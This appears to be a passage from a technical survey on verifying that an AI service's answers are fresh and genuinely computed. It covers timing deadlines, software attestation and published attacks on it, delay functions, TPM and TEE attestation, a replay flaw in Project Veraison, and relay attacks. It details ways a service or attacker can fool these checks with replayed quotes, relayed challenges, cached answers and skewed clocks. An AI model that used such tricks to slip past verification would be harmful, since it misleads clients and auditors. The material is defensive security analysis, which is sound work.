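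*h* + *d* < Δ < *f*.

Suppose the supplier report is 750 words long, the service needs up to 35 seconds, and the network adds up to one second. A typist at 100 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes, so a one-minute deadline would exclude someone working alone. It would not exclude twelve typists who each wrote about one supplier, since they could finish in under 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the accounts. To exclude them too, the client would have to set the deadline within two seconds of the slowest honest answer. No deadline that allows for the honest service excludes a cheaper model that writes the report in five seconds, because that model is faster.

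The client can measure *h* and *d*, but it can't know *f* without knowing the best possible attack. Security researchers have worked on this problem since 2004 in a setting where *h* and *f* often differ by about 1%.

### Timing a device's check of its own memory

*Software-based attestation* checks whether someone has altered the program on a device without secure hardware. The verifier sends a nonce, and the device uses it to compute a checksum, a short value that depends on the contents of its memory. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy of the correct program and compares the two. A compromised device could compute the correct checksum from a clean copy of the program, but this takes extra steps, and the verifier tries to detect the delay.

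SWATT, which Arvind Seshadri and three colleagues published in 2004, does this for small embedded devices. The nonce seeds a generator that picks memory addresses pseudorandomly, and the device mixes the contents of each address into the checksum. An attacker who has changed part of the memory can store the original contents elsewhere and redirect reads to them. But the attacker can't predict which reads will reach the changed part, so the attacker's code has to check every address.

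Suppose a device has 16,384 bytes of memory. Reading every byte at least once takes about 170,000 random reads on average. If each read takes 20 processor cycles and the attacker's test adds two, the altered device takes 10% longer, or about 0.46 seconds instead of 0.42 at eight million cycles a second. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the method for GPUs, points out that SWATT takes too long on machines with a lot of memory because it checks all of it.

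#### Pioneer

A year after SWATT, *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, applied the idea to a much more complicated processor, the Intel Pentium 4 Xeon. Pioneer first computes a checksum of only its own checking code. If the correct checksum arrives in time, the verifier trusts that code to measure and start another program.

The checksum runs in a loop, and cheating makes each pass take slightly longer. An attacker may save time elsewhere, for instance with a faster network connection, so the loop has to run enough times for the total delay to exceed that saving. If the attacker can save *a* seconds, the processor runs *c* cycles a second and cheating adds *o* cycles to each pass, the number of passes *n* has to satisfy *n* > *c* × *a* / *o*.

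Seshadri and colleagues assumed that an attacker could save up to 0.25 milliseconds by sending messages across the network instantly, and another 0.0016 milliseconds by loading the code into the processor's fast memory beforehand. The fastest attack they considered added 0.6 cycles to each pass. On their 2.8 GHz processor, the formula gives about 1.17 million passes. They rounded this up to 1.25 million and doubled it to allow for variation in the network.

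With 2.5 million passes, the honest code took about 49 milliseconds. The altered code's extra 0.6 cycles per pass added about 0.54 milliseconds, and the deadline was only 0.25 milliseconds after the honest code's expected finish. In two hours of tests at each of two places on a local network, the altered code missed the deadline every time. At one place, the honest code also missed it in 5 of 60 attempts. The researchers attributed this to a poor estimate of the network delay.

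These tests covered one attack, but the deadline has to be too short for any attack to meet. The researchers said that proving their checksum code was the fastest possible remained an open problem. They had arranged its instructions by trial and error because Intel did not publish the details they needed. They also found places where an extra instruction did not slow the code down, which an attacker might use to do extra work.

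Seshadri and colleagues also described an attack that Pioneer could not detect. A processor keeps one table of recent memory locations for instructions and another for data. An attacker can make the two disagree, so that the processor runs the altered code but reads the clean copy when the checksum reads the same address. The hardware does the redirecting, so the attacker doesn't need to test each address. Seshadri and colleagues proposed a defence but had not built it. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, lists this attack among the ways researchers found to defeat Pioneer, and adds that Pioneer does not account for attackers who control a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

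The device could also send the nonce to a faster computer. Pioneer's designers assume that it can't, and suggest connecting the device to the verifier by a single cable or configuring the network to block other traffic. Without that assumption, more passes would not help. If the network delay could reach 50 milliseconds, the same method would need about 470 million passes, which take about nine seconds. The altered code's answer would still arrive late, but a computer that added another 50 milliseconds of delay would need to be only about 0.5% faster than the device to make up for it.

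Such an assumption is needed because there are no secret keys. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, finds that software-based methods rely on stronger assumptions than other kinds of attestation. SCUBA, another method it compares, also needs part of the device's memory to be read-only.

#### Attacks on SWATT

The estimate of *f* also failed for SWATT. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, presented two general attacks and further attacks designed for SWATT and for a family of schemes based on Indisputable Code Execution.

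One general attack uses code compression. Some attestation schemes rely on the device having no spare memory in which to hide malicious code. Compressing the legitimate program makes room for the malicious code, and the device can restore the original bytes when the checksum reads them. The other attack uses return-oriented programming, which chains together short pieces of a legitimate program to do something its author never intended. An attacker can then misuse the device without leaving much foreign code for a checksum to detect.

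Castelluccia and colleagues ran all their attacks on commercially available sensors and argued that the targeted schemes would be hard to fix. A safe deadline requires a lower limit on *f*, but their results show that measuring the delay from one attack gives only an upper limit, because a better attack may be faster. The results don't show that every timing check fails.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) calls SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic because they offer no formal lower bound on how much work an attacker can hide. It also says attackers can defeat them by replaying old responses, but a verifier that sends a new nonce each time prevents a simple replay.

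Some later work tries to prove the bound. According to Ivanov and colleagues, in 2019 Gligor and Woo designed checksums with provably minimal time and memory use. The proofs assume a simplified computer in which every instruction takes one unit of time, and the computation can take minutes. Other researchers have adapted the older approach to new devices. Surminski, for example, presents RealSWATT as the first version for embedded systems that have their own real-time deadlines.

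#### SAGE on a GPU

SAGE applies the method to the NVIDIA A100, a GPU that many data centres have used for AI. The verifier runs in an isolated area of the processor in the same machine, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU, so network delay hardly matters. The checksum keeps the whole GPU busy to leave an attacker no idle hardware for running other code.

Ivanov and colleagues ran the checksum 100 times and measured an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit at two and a half standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, and expected to reject about 0.5% of honest runs. The loop had 428 instructions. When they added one more that does nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest time they report for this version was 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

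The test left out one of the checksum's main defences. An attacker can run altered code in one place while computing the checksum over a clean copy in another. To prevent this, SAGE has the checksum code rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, so an attacker would have to make the same changes in two places. With this defence on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak performance because it spent time waiting for the new instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this idle time makes added instructions harder to detect.

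They found a way to fill the idle time, but with this change the checksum took 12.4 seconds on the GPU, and the verifier needed between 8 and 39 minutes to compute the right answer, depending on its processor. They judged this too slow to be practical. Even for the half-second version, the verifier needed 21.6 seconds on one machine and 102 seconds on the other. The verifier can compute the answer before it sends the nonce, so this time doesn't affect the deadline, but every check requires a new calculation.

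SAGE also assumes that no faster GPU is within reach. A GPU 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds on the half-second checksum. On the local network in the Pioneer tests, a round trip took less than 0.25 milliseconds, so a nearby machine could easily help. The researchers suggest shortening the checksum until the network delay reveals the helper. A checksum one-twentieth as long would take about 25 milliseconds, but a GPU twice as fast would still save 12 milliseconds. The extra instruction would add only about 0.18 milliseconds, which would be hard to detect unless the random variation also shrank.

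### Proving speed with a delay function

A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) provides a better argument about the fastest possible time. Computing it takes a set number of steps, and each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. A common design squares a number *T* times in a mathematical group whose size nobody knows. The prover returns the result with a short proof that anyone can check without repeating the squarings. Someone who knew the group's size could take a shortcut, so the security depends on how the group was chosen.

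In *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, a preprint released in September 2026, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova ask whether such a proof can show that someone answered faster than a stated class of machine could have. They first explain why a VDF alone can't show this.

Suppose a company announces, "Our new chip did a million steps in five seconds," and runs the VDF on a hash of that message. The proof is valid only for that message, but the company could have chosen the message a month ago and computed the proof on a slow laptop, because nothing in the input depends on later events. A server timestamp does not help, because it shows when the company published the proof, not when it began computing.

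The remedy is to make the VDF's starting value depend on a fresh challenge. In the preprint's protocol:

1. A randomness beacon publishes a session number and an unpredictable value *r* at time *t*₀.
2. The prover hashes together a protocol label, the session number, *r*, a hash of its message, the number of steps *T* and a description of the VDF's settings. The result is the VDF's starting value.
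3. The prover computes the VDF and sends the result and proof to one or more independent public logs, which record their arrival at time *t*₁.
4. The verifier checks the beacon's record and the log entries, works out the starting value for itself, and checks the proof.
5. The verifier accepts if *t*₁ − *t*₀ < *T*/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the most steps per second that the stated class of machine can perform.

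Because the starting value depends on *r*, the prover cannot begin before *t*₀. A machine that performs at most *ρ* steps a second needs at least *T*/*ρ* seconds to produce an answer that the verifier would accept. In practice, the verifier adds a margin to the measured time for clock errors and network delay.

#### A five-second answer

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova timed a public verifiable delay function (VDF) program on one Apple M4 computer, with ten runs at each of six step counts. A million steps took a median of 7.02 seconds, or about 142,400 steps a second, and checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds. Checking loses this speed advantage when the delay is short. With 100 steps, computing the result and checking it each took about 10 milliseconds.

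Suppose the verifier uses the M4's measured speed as *ρ* and asks for a million steps, so that *T*/*ρ* is 7.02 seconds. The verifier accepts an answer that takes five seconds. To answer that quickly, the prover must have averaged at least 200,000 steps a second, about 1.4 times the M4's speed. Ordinary variation on the M4 is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation was only about 0.12 seconds.

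An honest prover with the same M4 would fail because it needs about seven seconds, and an answer passes only if it is too fast for every machine in the stated class. The protocol therefore tests for exceptional speed and can't serve as a routine check that a report is recent. For a routine check, the client needs a deadline that an honest prover can meet, as in the inequality at the start of this section.

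The conclusion also depends on the choice of *ρ*. If the verifier expands the class to include machines that run 250,000 steps a second, the limit falls to four seconds and the five-second answer no longer passes. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova warn that a laptop benchmark does not show how fast specialised chips or better software could be. They ask verifiers to publish *ρ* and the measurements behind it before releasing the challenge, so that others can dispute the figure.

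A pass may also mean that one of the other assumptions is false. An M4 could be recorded as answering within five seconds of the official release if its owner got *r* two and a half seconds early or made the logs show an earlier arrival. Someone who knew the group's size would not need a fast machine. These explanations become more likely as the claimed speed increases. The program's largest possible *T*, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, would take the M4 four million years, so if a valid answer arrived in a minute, a secret shortcut would be a far more likely explanation than a fast computer.

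#### Whose computer it was

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova also prove what they call an identity-blindness lemma. Suppose two provers produce accepted records with exactly the same probabilities, and the records contain nothing tied to either prover, such as a signature. Then nobody who sees only the record can do better than guessing which prover made it. The proof takes two lines, because any test applied to identical inputs gives identical results.

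The lemma assumes that the records look the same, but they may differ in arrival times. If the record includes those times, a verifier can distinguish a prover that always answers in five seconds from one that always takes seven. But the owner of a slow laptop can send the challenge to someone with a fast chip and forward the result, so that the record shows the fast chip's time. A signature can tie the answer to a key, but the verifier still has to know who holds the key and cannot tell from the signature which machine ran the steps.

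The preprint's benchmark did not use a live beacon or public logs, and the researchers say it did not test the complete protocol. They did check that a proof fails when someone changes the message.

#### Using the delay the other way

The same proof can show the client that some time passed, without requiring exceptional speed. Suppose the service finishes the supplier report, uses the report's hash as the message, and returns a proof of a million steps at 09:00:40. If no available machine can exceed 250,000 steps a second, the computation took at least four seconds, so the service had settled on the text by 09:00:36.

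Like a signature, the proof can cover last week's report as easily as a new one. It also isn't evidence that a language model did much computation to produce the report, because the four seconds were spent squaring numbers.

### Deadlines for language-model answers

A language model also works partly in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a model can write at most 100 tokens a second, a 40-second limit allows at most 4,000 tokens in one continuous piece of text, including any hidden reasoning. A service that claims to have reasoned about *r* for 50,000 tokens in that time would need a model 12.5 times as fast.

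A deadline doesn't limit the total amount of work in this way. With enough GPUs, a service can generate a thousand reports side by side in the time it takes to write one, and then send the best. It can also divide the twelve suppliers among twelve copies of the model.

The time an honest answer should take is hard to predict. Services use different hardware and usually process several customers' requests in a batch, which can slow each answer when many arrive together. Answers may vary in length from day to day, and a reasoning model may produce a lot of hidden text before the first visible word. Prompt caching can make some answers several times faster than others.

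The delay varies a good deal even for one-word answers. For a few of Bruckner's questions, the median delay was less than half the model's usual delay, which he attributed to server load. Pioneer and SAGE could detect timing changes of about 1%, but this relied on knowing the exact hardware and controlling everything it ran. An ordinary client of an AI service can't know the exact hardware or control what runs on it.

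The client can reduce variation in response time by fixing the report's length, sending requests at different times of day, and timing the first token separately from the rest. Timing each token as it arrives gives a rough speed that depends less on the answer's length. But the service can hold tokens back and release them at any pace, so a believable speed is weak evidence of live generation. A speed well above anything the named model has achieved is more useful, since it suggests a stored answer, a different model or a faster machine than the client expected.

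The client can set the deadline by timing a few hundred answers from a service it trusts and choosing a limit that 99% of them meet. An honest service would still have a 36% chance of missing at least one deadline over 44 requests, so the client should treat one or two late answers as a lack of evidence of speed, not as proof of cheating.

Small delays are almost impossible to detect this way. Suppose honest answers take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of six seconds, and forwarding requests to another company adds 0.2 seconds. To detect this delay with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the client would need nearly 10,000 requests, even if the average speed of the service never changed. If the other company's model were slightly faster, the delay would disappear.

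Deadlines work better when the behaviour they are meant to exclude takes much longer than the honest behaviour. Xu and colleagues' ACAPTCHA uses a time limit in this way and is meant to keep out human readers. A one-minute limit can also stop a service from sending the supplier report to an accountant for a thorough review after *r* arrives, but it won't stop someone from spending five seconds changing one debt.

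Some checks take much longer than generating the answer they support. Song's proofs take minutes to produce even for a very small model, so a client that demanded one within a minute would reject every honest service. The client can instead require the report and a commitment to the record of its computation within a minute, and accept the proof later.

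## Freshness checks in remote attestation

Pioneer and SAGE need tight deadlines because the devices they check have no secret keys. If a device has a signing key that its own software can't read, the verifier can ask for a signed report on the device's state instead of timing a checksum. But the signature on an old report stays valid, so a device that was clean last month and runs malware today could keep sending last month's report. Remote attestation therefore needs a freshness check too.

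### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (IETF RFC 9334, 2023), divides attestation into three main roles. The *attester*, or prover, measures its own state, for example by hashing the software it has loaded, and signs the measurements to produce *evidence*. The *verifier* compares the evidence with known values for approved hardware and software and issues a verdict. The *relying party* uses the verdict to make a decision.

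One party can hold several roles. Suppose the report service runs its model in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. The TEE is the attester and the client is the relying party. The client can also be the verifier, or it can leave the comparison to a specialist.

In one use case in RFC 9334, a manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret, so it sends the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. If the manufacturer accepted old evidence, an attacker could record evidence from a clean device, take over the device, and then replay the evidence to get the key.

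### Clocks, nonces and epochs

Verifiers commonly check the age of evidence in one of three ways. With *synchronised clocks*, the attester signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier subtracts that time from its own clock reading. This takes no extra messages, but many TEEs have no clock and have to get the time from software outside the TEE. An operator who controls that software can make the evidence look newer than it is.

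The verifier sends a *nonce*, which the attester signs along with the measurements. If the verifier sent the nonce at 09:00:00 and finishes its checks at 09:00:02, the signature is at most two seconds old. Sending a nonce adds a round trip, which some protocols have no room for. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, consider a device that asks an authority to certify its key. This request is normally a single message, so their draft adds an earlier exchange in which the device asks for a nonce.

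With *epoch IDs*, a distributor regularly sends the same value to all attesters and verifiers, and each attester signs the latest one it has received. If 10,000 servers attest once a minute, a verifier that uses nonces must create and remember 10,000 nonces a minute. With one-minute epochs, it needs to remember only the current ID and the previous one, which it accepts so that evidence in transit doesn't fail when the epoch changes. The evidence can then be nearly two minutes old, and anyone who copies it can reuse it during that time.

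| Method | Extra round trip | What the verifier stores | Clocks that must be right | Greatest age of an accepted signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised clocks | No | Nothing | Attester's and verifier's | The verifier's limit plus the clock error |
| Nonce | Yes | Every unanswered nonce | Verifier's | The time since the verifier sent the nonce |
| Epoch ID | No | The last few IDs | Distributor's | The accepted epochs plus any delay in delivering new IDs |

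The methods also work together. If a TEE has a tamper-proof clock that is set incorrectly, one nonce exchange can measure the clock's error, and later evidence can then use timestamps.

The verdict can be old even if the evidence was new when the verifier saw it. In RFC 9334's passport model, the attester obtains a verdict once and shows it to many relying parties. A relying party can send its own nonce, but this shows only that the attester presented the verdict just now. To learn the verdict's age, the relying party has to check the expiry time or trust the attester to say when it produced the evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party passes the evidence to the verifier and gets the verdict straight back, so a single nonce can show that both are recent.

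An attacker on the network can defeat epoch IDs by delaying them. Suppose a compromised router stops new IDs from reaching the verifier at 09:00. At 09:05 the attacker takes over a server and replays evidence that the server signed at 09:00. The verifier has received no newer ID, so it accepts the evidence. Signing the IDs doesn't help, because every ID in this attack is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues note that detecting lost or reordered IDs doesn't stop a delay either. A verifier with even a rough timer of its own could detect that no new ID had arrived for five minutes.

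#### The 2026 Epoch Markers draft

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines message formats for epoch IDs. It is an IETF working-group draft, last revised in July 2026, and not yet a standard. It calls the distributor of these IDs an Epoch Bell. A marker can be a timestamp, a shared arbitrary value, a list of such values or a counter.

Some of these types date evidence better than others. A counter is predictable, so an attester that signs only the number can prepare evidence for epochs that haven't begun. The draft allows the attester to include either the bare value or the whole message that the Bell signed. The whole message is safer because nobody without the Bell's key can produce that signature in advance.

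For devices on very slow links, Birkholz and colleagues suggested in the March 2026 version that the Bell could send a list of challenges in advance, and that the device could use the next one each time it attests. Before tampering with the device, an attacker could have it sign evidence for every challenge on the list, then release the evidence piece by piece.

Unlike the March version, the July version includes the *epoclet*, a type for verifiers that run on many servers. An ordinary nonce works only if the server that receives the evidence knows which nonce another server issued. An epoclet contains the time in seconds, up to 20 bytes of padding and an authentication tag that the servers compute with a shared secret key, so any of the servers can check that one of them issued it, and when. It is 44 to 64 bytes long, which fits the size limit that attestation interfaces commonly place on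 a challenge.

An attester can't compute the tag in advance, so an epoclet is a sound challenge for dating evidence. But, as with any time window, the servers must record used epoclets to reject repeats. The servers may also issue identical epoclets within the same second. The draft allows any padding, so random bytes there would make each epoclet different.

A verifier that wants to tie evidence to one session can have the attester sign a nonce and an epoch marker together. The nonce is only for that verifier, while the marker can show other parties how old the evidence is. Those parties have to trust the Bell, which issues the markers, because a dishonest operator or anyone who steals its key can issue markers that look valid.

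### Inside a TPM quote

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and keeps a record of the software a computer loads. It keeps this record in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. When the computer adds a measurement, the TPM replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the measurement. The result depends on all the measurements and their order, so malware that appears in the record can't remove itself without restarting the computer.

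A *quote* is a signed summary of these registers. With a nonce, the exchange works like this:

1. The verifier draws a nonce and sends it with a list of the registers it wants to check.
2. Software on the computer passes both to the TPM.
3. The TPM reads the registers and hashes their values into one digest. It puts the digest and the nonce into a single structure, with the nonce in a field for *qualifying data*.
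4. The TPM signs the structure with its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and compares the digest with the value for approved software.

If all three checks pass, the TPM signed the quote after the verifier released the nonce, and it read the registers at that time. Software carrying the messages can't substitute old register values because the TPM reads them itself.

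The measurements in those registers may be much older. If the computer measured its operating system when it started ten days ago, a two-second-old quote contains a ten-day-old measurement. Tschofenig and colleagues point out that a new nonce requires a new signature but doesn't require the device to collect every measurement again. In Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, the attester can report how long it has held a measurement. The verifier adds this to the time since it sent the nonce, which gives 864,002 seconds in this example. It has to trust the attester's report for the first 864,000 of those seconds.

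An old measurement can still be accurate, since a bootloader changes only when someone updates it. However, a TPM records what other software reports to it and doesn't inspect the computer's memory, so an attacker who takes over a running program without triggering a new measurement leaves the registers unchanged.

The computer's state can also change just after the quote. If an attacker loads malware at 09:00:03, a quote that the TPM signed at 09:00:02 won't show it, even if the supplier report arrives at 09:00:40. The client can ask for a second quote with a new nonce once it has the report. Software can't return the registers to their earlier values without a restart, so the second quote will show any measured change in between, though neither quote will show an unmeasured one. TPM 2.0 quotes include a count of restarts, so the verifier can tell whether the attacker restarted the computer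 to hide the change.

### A verifier that skipped the comparison

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that serves as a reference for other developers. Sokolov's *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026) reported that two of Veraison's components never compared the nonce.

Sokolov tested a way to make AI agents' records of their actions harder to falsify. He used a TPM emulated in software, added a hash of an action's outcome to one of its registers, and sent the resulting quotes to Veraison. Veraison accepted a good quote and rejected two others, one with a different outcome in the register and one in which he had changed a byte of the signed data. But its checks would not reject a good quote replayed in a later session.

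Veraison creates a nonce for each session, but leaves the comparison to a separate component, called a scheme, for each type of evidence. The scheme Sokolov tested, tpm-enacttrust, checked the signature and the register digest. He searched its code for the nonce or the field that holds it and found neither. He found the same omission in the code of another TPM scheme, parsec-tpm. Three schemes for other platforms, psa-iot, arm-cca and sevsnp, did compare the nonce and reject a mismatch.

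The problem was hard to notice because the verdict included the right nonce, which Veraison had copied from its own record of the session rather than from the quote. A relying party that compared the verdict's nonce with its session's nonce would always find a match, even if the quote was a year old. The report service could produce the same misleading match by pasting the client's string at the top of a stored report.

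Sokolov's fix adds one line that makes the nonce inside the quote available to Veraison's policy system, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With the fix, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected a byte-identical copy in a new one.

The two copies of the nonce arrived in slightly different text encodings, one using "+" and "/" where the other used "-" and "_". About 74% of random 32-byte nonces contain at least one of these characters, so comparing the text directly would have rejected most genuine quotes. An operator who saw that might well have switched the check off.

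Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison on 28 June 2026, before publishing his work. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that makes the quote's nonce available and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include Sokolov's policy for comparing the nonces, so anyone who runs one of these schemes has reason to test whether their own installation rejects a replayed quote.

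The use of a software TPM limits what the experiment shows about hardware. However, a physical TPM would not have fixed the flaw, because it was the verifier that lacked the comparison. Sokolov tested only tpm-enacttrust from end to end, and he describes the flaw as a missing check in a reference scheme, not in a production service.

### A fresh quote with an old report

Even a correct nonce comparison may provide no evidence about the AI output. Suppose the report service has a genuine TEE. The client sends a nonce and gets back a valid quote, along with last week's supplier report. The quote passes every check because it describes only the machine, not the report.

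The client's original challenge worked differently, since the order of the suppliers in the text depended on *r*. Attestation can also cover the text if an approved program signs a receipt for it:

| | Challenge in the text | Quote alone | Receipt from an attested program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data | None needed | Nonce and measurements | Nonce and hashes of the request and output |
| What depends on the nonce | The text | The quote's signature | The receipt's signature |
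| What the client trusts | That nobody knew *r* early | The hardware, its keys and the list of approved software | The same, plus the program's behaviour |
| What a pass shows | Somebody completed the text after *r* came out | A machine with a genuine key reported these measurements after the nonce came out | The program that holds the key signed for this output after the nonce came out |

As in Guan's AEX, one signature must cover the output's hash, the request's hash and the nonce. Otherwise the service could swap the output, change the request or replay an old exchange.

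Sokolov's quotes covered an outcome and a nonce with one signature, because the hash of the outcome was in a register and the nonce was in the qualifying data. But this only shows the agent's record existed when the TPM signed. The agent could have acted a week ago and had its record measured and quoted today.

#### Attested inference receipts

The TEE could produce a new hardware quote for each answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format that lets one quote support many answers:

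1. A program inside the TEE generates a signing key for receipts.
2. The TEE hardware signs an attestation document that contains measurements of the program and ties them to the new public key.
3. For each request, the program runs the model and signs a receipt. This contains hashes of the request, the response, the model's files and the attestation document, as well as the time. If the client supplied a nonce, the receipt contains that too.
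4. The client checks the receipt's signature, compares the nonce, and recomputes the hashes of the request and response.
5. The client or its verifier checks the attestation document. It must contain the key that signed the receipt, and its measurements must match an approved program.

The nonce dates the receipt, but the attestation document may date from when the program started. An attacker who took over the program later could sign false receipts, and the old document would still describe the approved program.

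Even an uncompromised program can sign a receipt for old text if its code allows this. For example, a program with a response cache can return a stored report and put the new nonce in the receipt, and all five steps will succeed. The measurement identifies the program's code but doesn't show what the code does, so someone the client trusts has to read it. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hashes alone don't prove that the model produced the response from that request.

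A client can reduce its dependence on the program by also making the task depend on *r*, as with the order of the suppliers.

The nonce is optional in AIR, and the time in a receipt is a poor substitute. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the two TEE platforms the format supports, the program reads the time from the host computer's clock. An operator could set that clock a week ahead, have an unmodified program write and sign a report, and deliver it a week later, when its date would look current. A client without a nonce can still reject duplicates by storing each receipt's unique number, but that wouldn't catch this report, because the client hasn't received it before.

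For receipts presented as coming from a TEE, the draft requires at least one of these two checks. On Intel TDX, the other supported platform, a client may need both. The draft's construction puts a session nonce in the hardware quote, and any nonce in a receipt must match it, so all receipts under that quote share one nonce. A client that asks the same question twice in a session could receive the first answer again with its original receipt, and could detect the repeat only from the receipt's number.

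Tsyrulnikov says the nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it, and leaves later audits to outside systems such as public logs. As with the supplier report, an auditor would also need the nonce to come from a public beacon.

AIR is one person's proposal to the IETF. It comes from his company, Cyntrisec, whose software implements it as a demonstration. The software performs the full check of TEE origin only on Nitro. On TDX it uses one quote from start-up and a separate one for the receipt key, which doesn't meet the draft's conditions for claiming that a receipt came from a TEE.

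#### When the model runs on a GPU

Large language models do most of their computation on GPUs, but an AIR receipt covers only the TEE on the CPU. In February 2026 Cyntrisec produced a valid receipt on a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has a confidential-computing mode. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in that mode.

For that, the client needs evidence from the GPU itself. An H100 can sign a report containing its own measurements and a nonce chosen by the requester. Tschofenig and colleagues describe how a lead attester can pass one nonce to every component of a device and bundle the components' evidence. If a component needs a nonce of a different length, the evidence format can define a rule for deriving it, which the verifier also applies.

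If the CPU's quote and the GPU's report contain the same nonce, both signatures are new. This doesn't show that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine, because the service could run the model on an unprotected GPU and send the nonce to a protected one elsewhere. Neither signature covers the supplier report.

The program on the CPU can close this gap by checking the GPU. On an H100 system, the GPU's driver runs inside the CPU's TEE and sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. The program can verify the GPU's report before sending it any weights or prompts. If the CPU's quote shows that an approved program always does this, the client has indirect evidence about the GPU. But the program may have checked the GPU only at start-up, in which case that evidence is older than the client's nonce. The program still has to sign a receipt to cover the answer as well.

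### A genuine machine somewhere else

A server can also relay an attestation challenge, as a service can relay a prompt to a cheaper model. In 2008 the security researcher Bryan Parno described a version he called the cuckoo attack. A user wants to know whether the computer in front of them is free of malware. Malware on it forwards the user's challenge to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine TPM and approved software. The attacker's computer signs the fresh nonce, and the malware passes the quote back to the user. The quote passes every check even though it describes the attacker's computer instead of the user's.

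A better nonce would not help, because the malware forwards whatever nonce the user sends. A deadline for the reply is unlikely to help either, since a TPM takes much longer to sign than a nearby computer takes to forward a message.

The user can defeat the attack if they know in advance which key belongs to the computer. Parno suggested that the manufacturer could put a barcode on the case with a hash of the TPM's key. The malware could still forward the challenge, but the other computer's TPM would sign with the wrong key. For a data centre, an inspector could list the keys when the machines arrive. The list is only as reliable as the process used to make it, and the inspector has to update it when someone replaces a part. A known key also doesn't prevent the operator from moving the machine to another building.

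A client of a cloud service usually doesn't need a particular machine to answer, as long as an approved program on a genuine machine handles its data. The client can therefore tie the evidence to the connection rather than to a particular machine. The program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) generates the key pair for the encrypted connection and includes the public key in its evidence. The client then checks that the connection uses the same key.

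Tsyrulnikov specifies how to do this on Intel TDX, where a quote has room for 64 bytes of the program's own data. The program fills those bytes with a single hash of a label, the platform's name, the protocol version, the connection's public key, the receipt-signing key, the session nonce and an optional hash of other evidence. It puts a length in front of each field that could vary, which prevents the kind of confusion between fields that Syverson found in the protocol between Ann and Bob.

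Suppose an impostor relays the nonce to a genuine TEE but gives the client its own connection key. The hash the client computes with that key won't match the one in the quote. If the impostor gives the client the TEE's key instead, the hash matches, but the impostor can't decrypt the traffic or answer in the TEE's place, so it can only relay messages between the client and the genuine program.

This doesn't solve the problem of the user in Parno's example. The user would have a secure connection to the attacker's clean computer and still know nothing about the one on the desk. For a remote client, the method can fail in other ways:

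- The connection may end at a web gateway outside the TEE. The client then sees the gateway's key, and the gateway can read and change everything.
- The approved program may itself forward the prompt to another company's model. Its key, connection and receipts would all be genuine, so the client has to rely on someone having checked the code.
- An attacker may extract the attestation key from a single genuine chip. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip would then accept forged evidence from any computer the attacker chose. Accepting only chips on a known list limits the damage to those chips.
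- An attacker may steal the program's receipt-signing key. AIR's checks catch a receipt that pairs this key with a different attestation document, but not one that pairs it with the original document. The client can shorten the time for which a stolen key is useful by requiring a new key and a new quote for each session.
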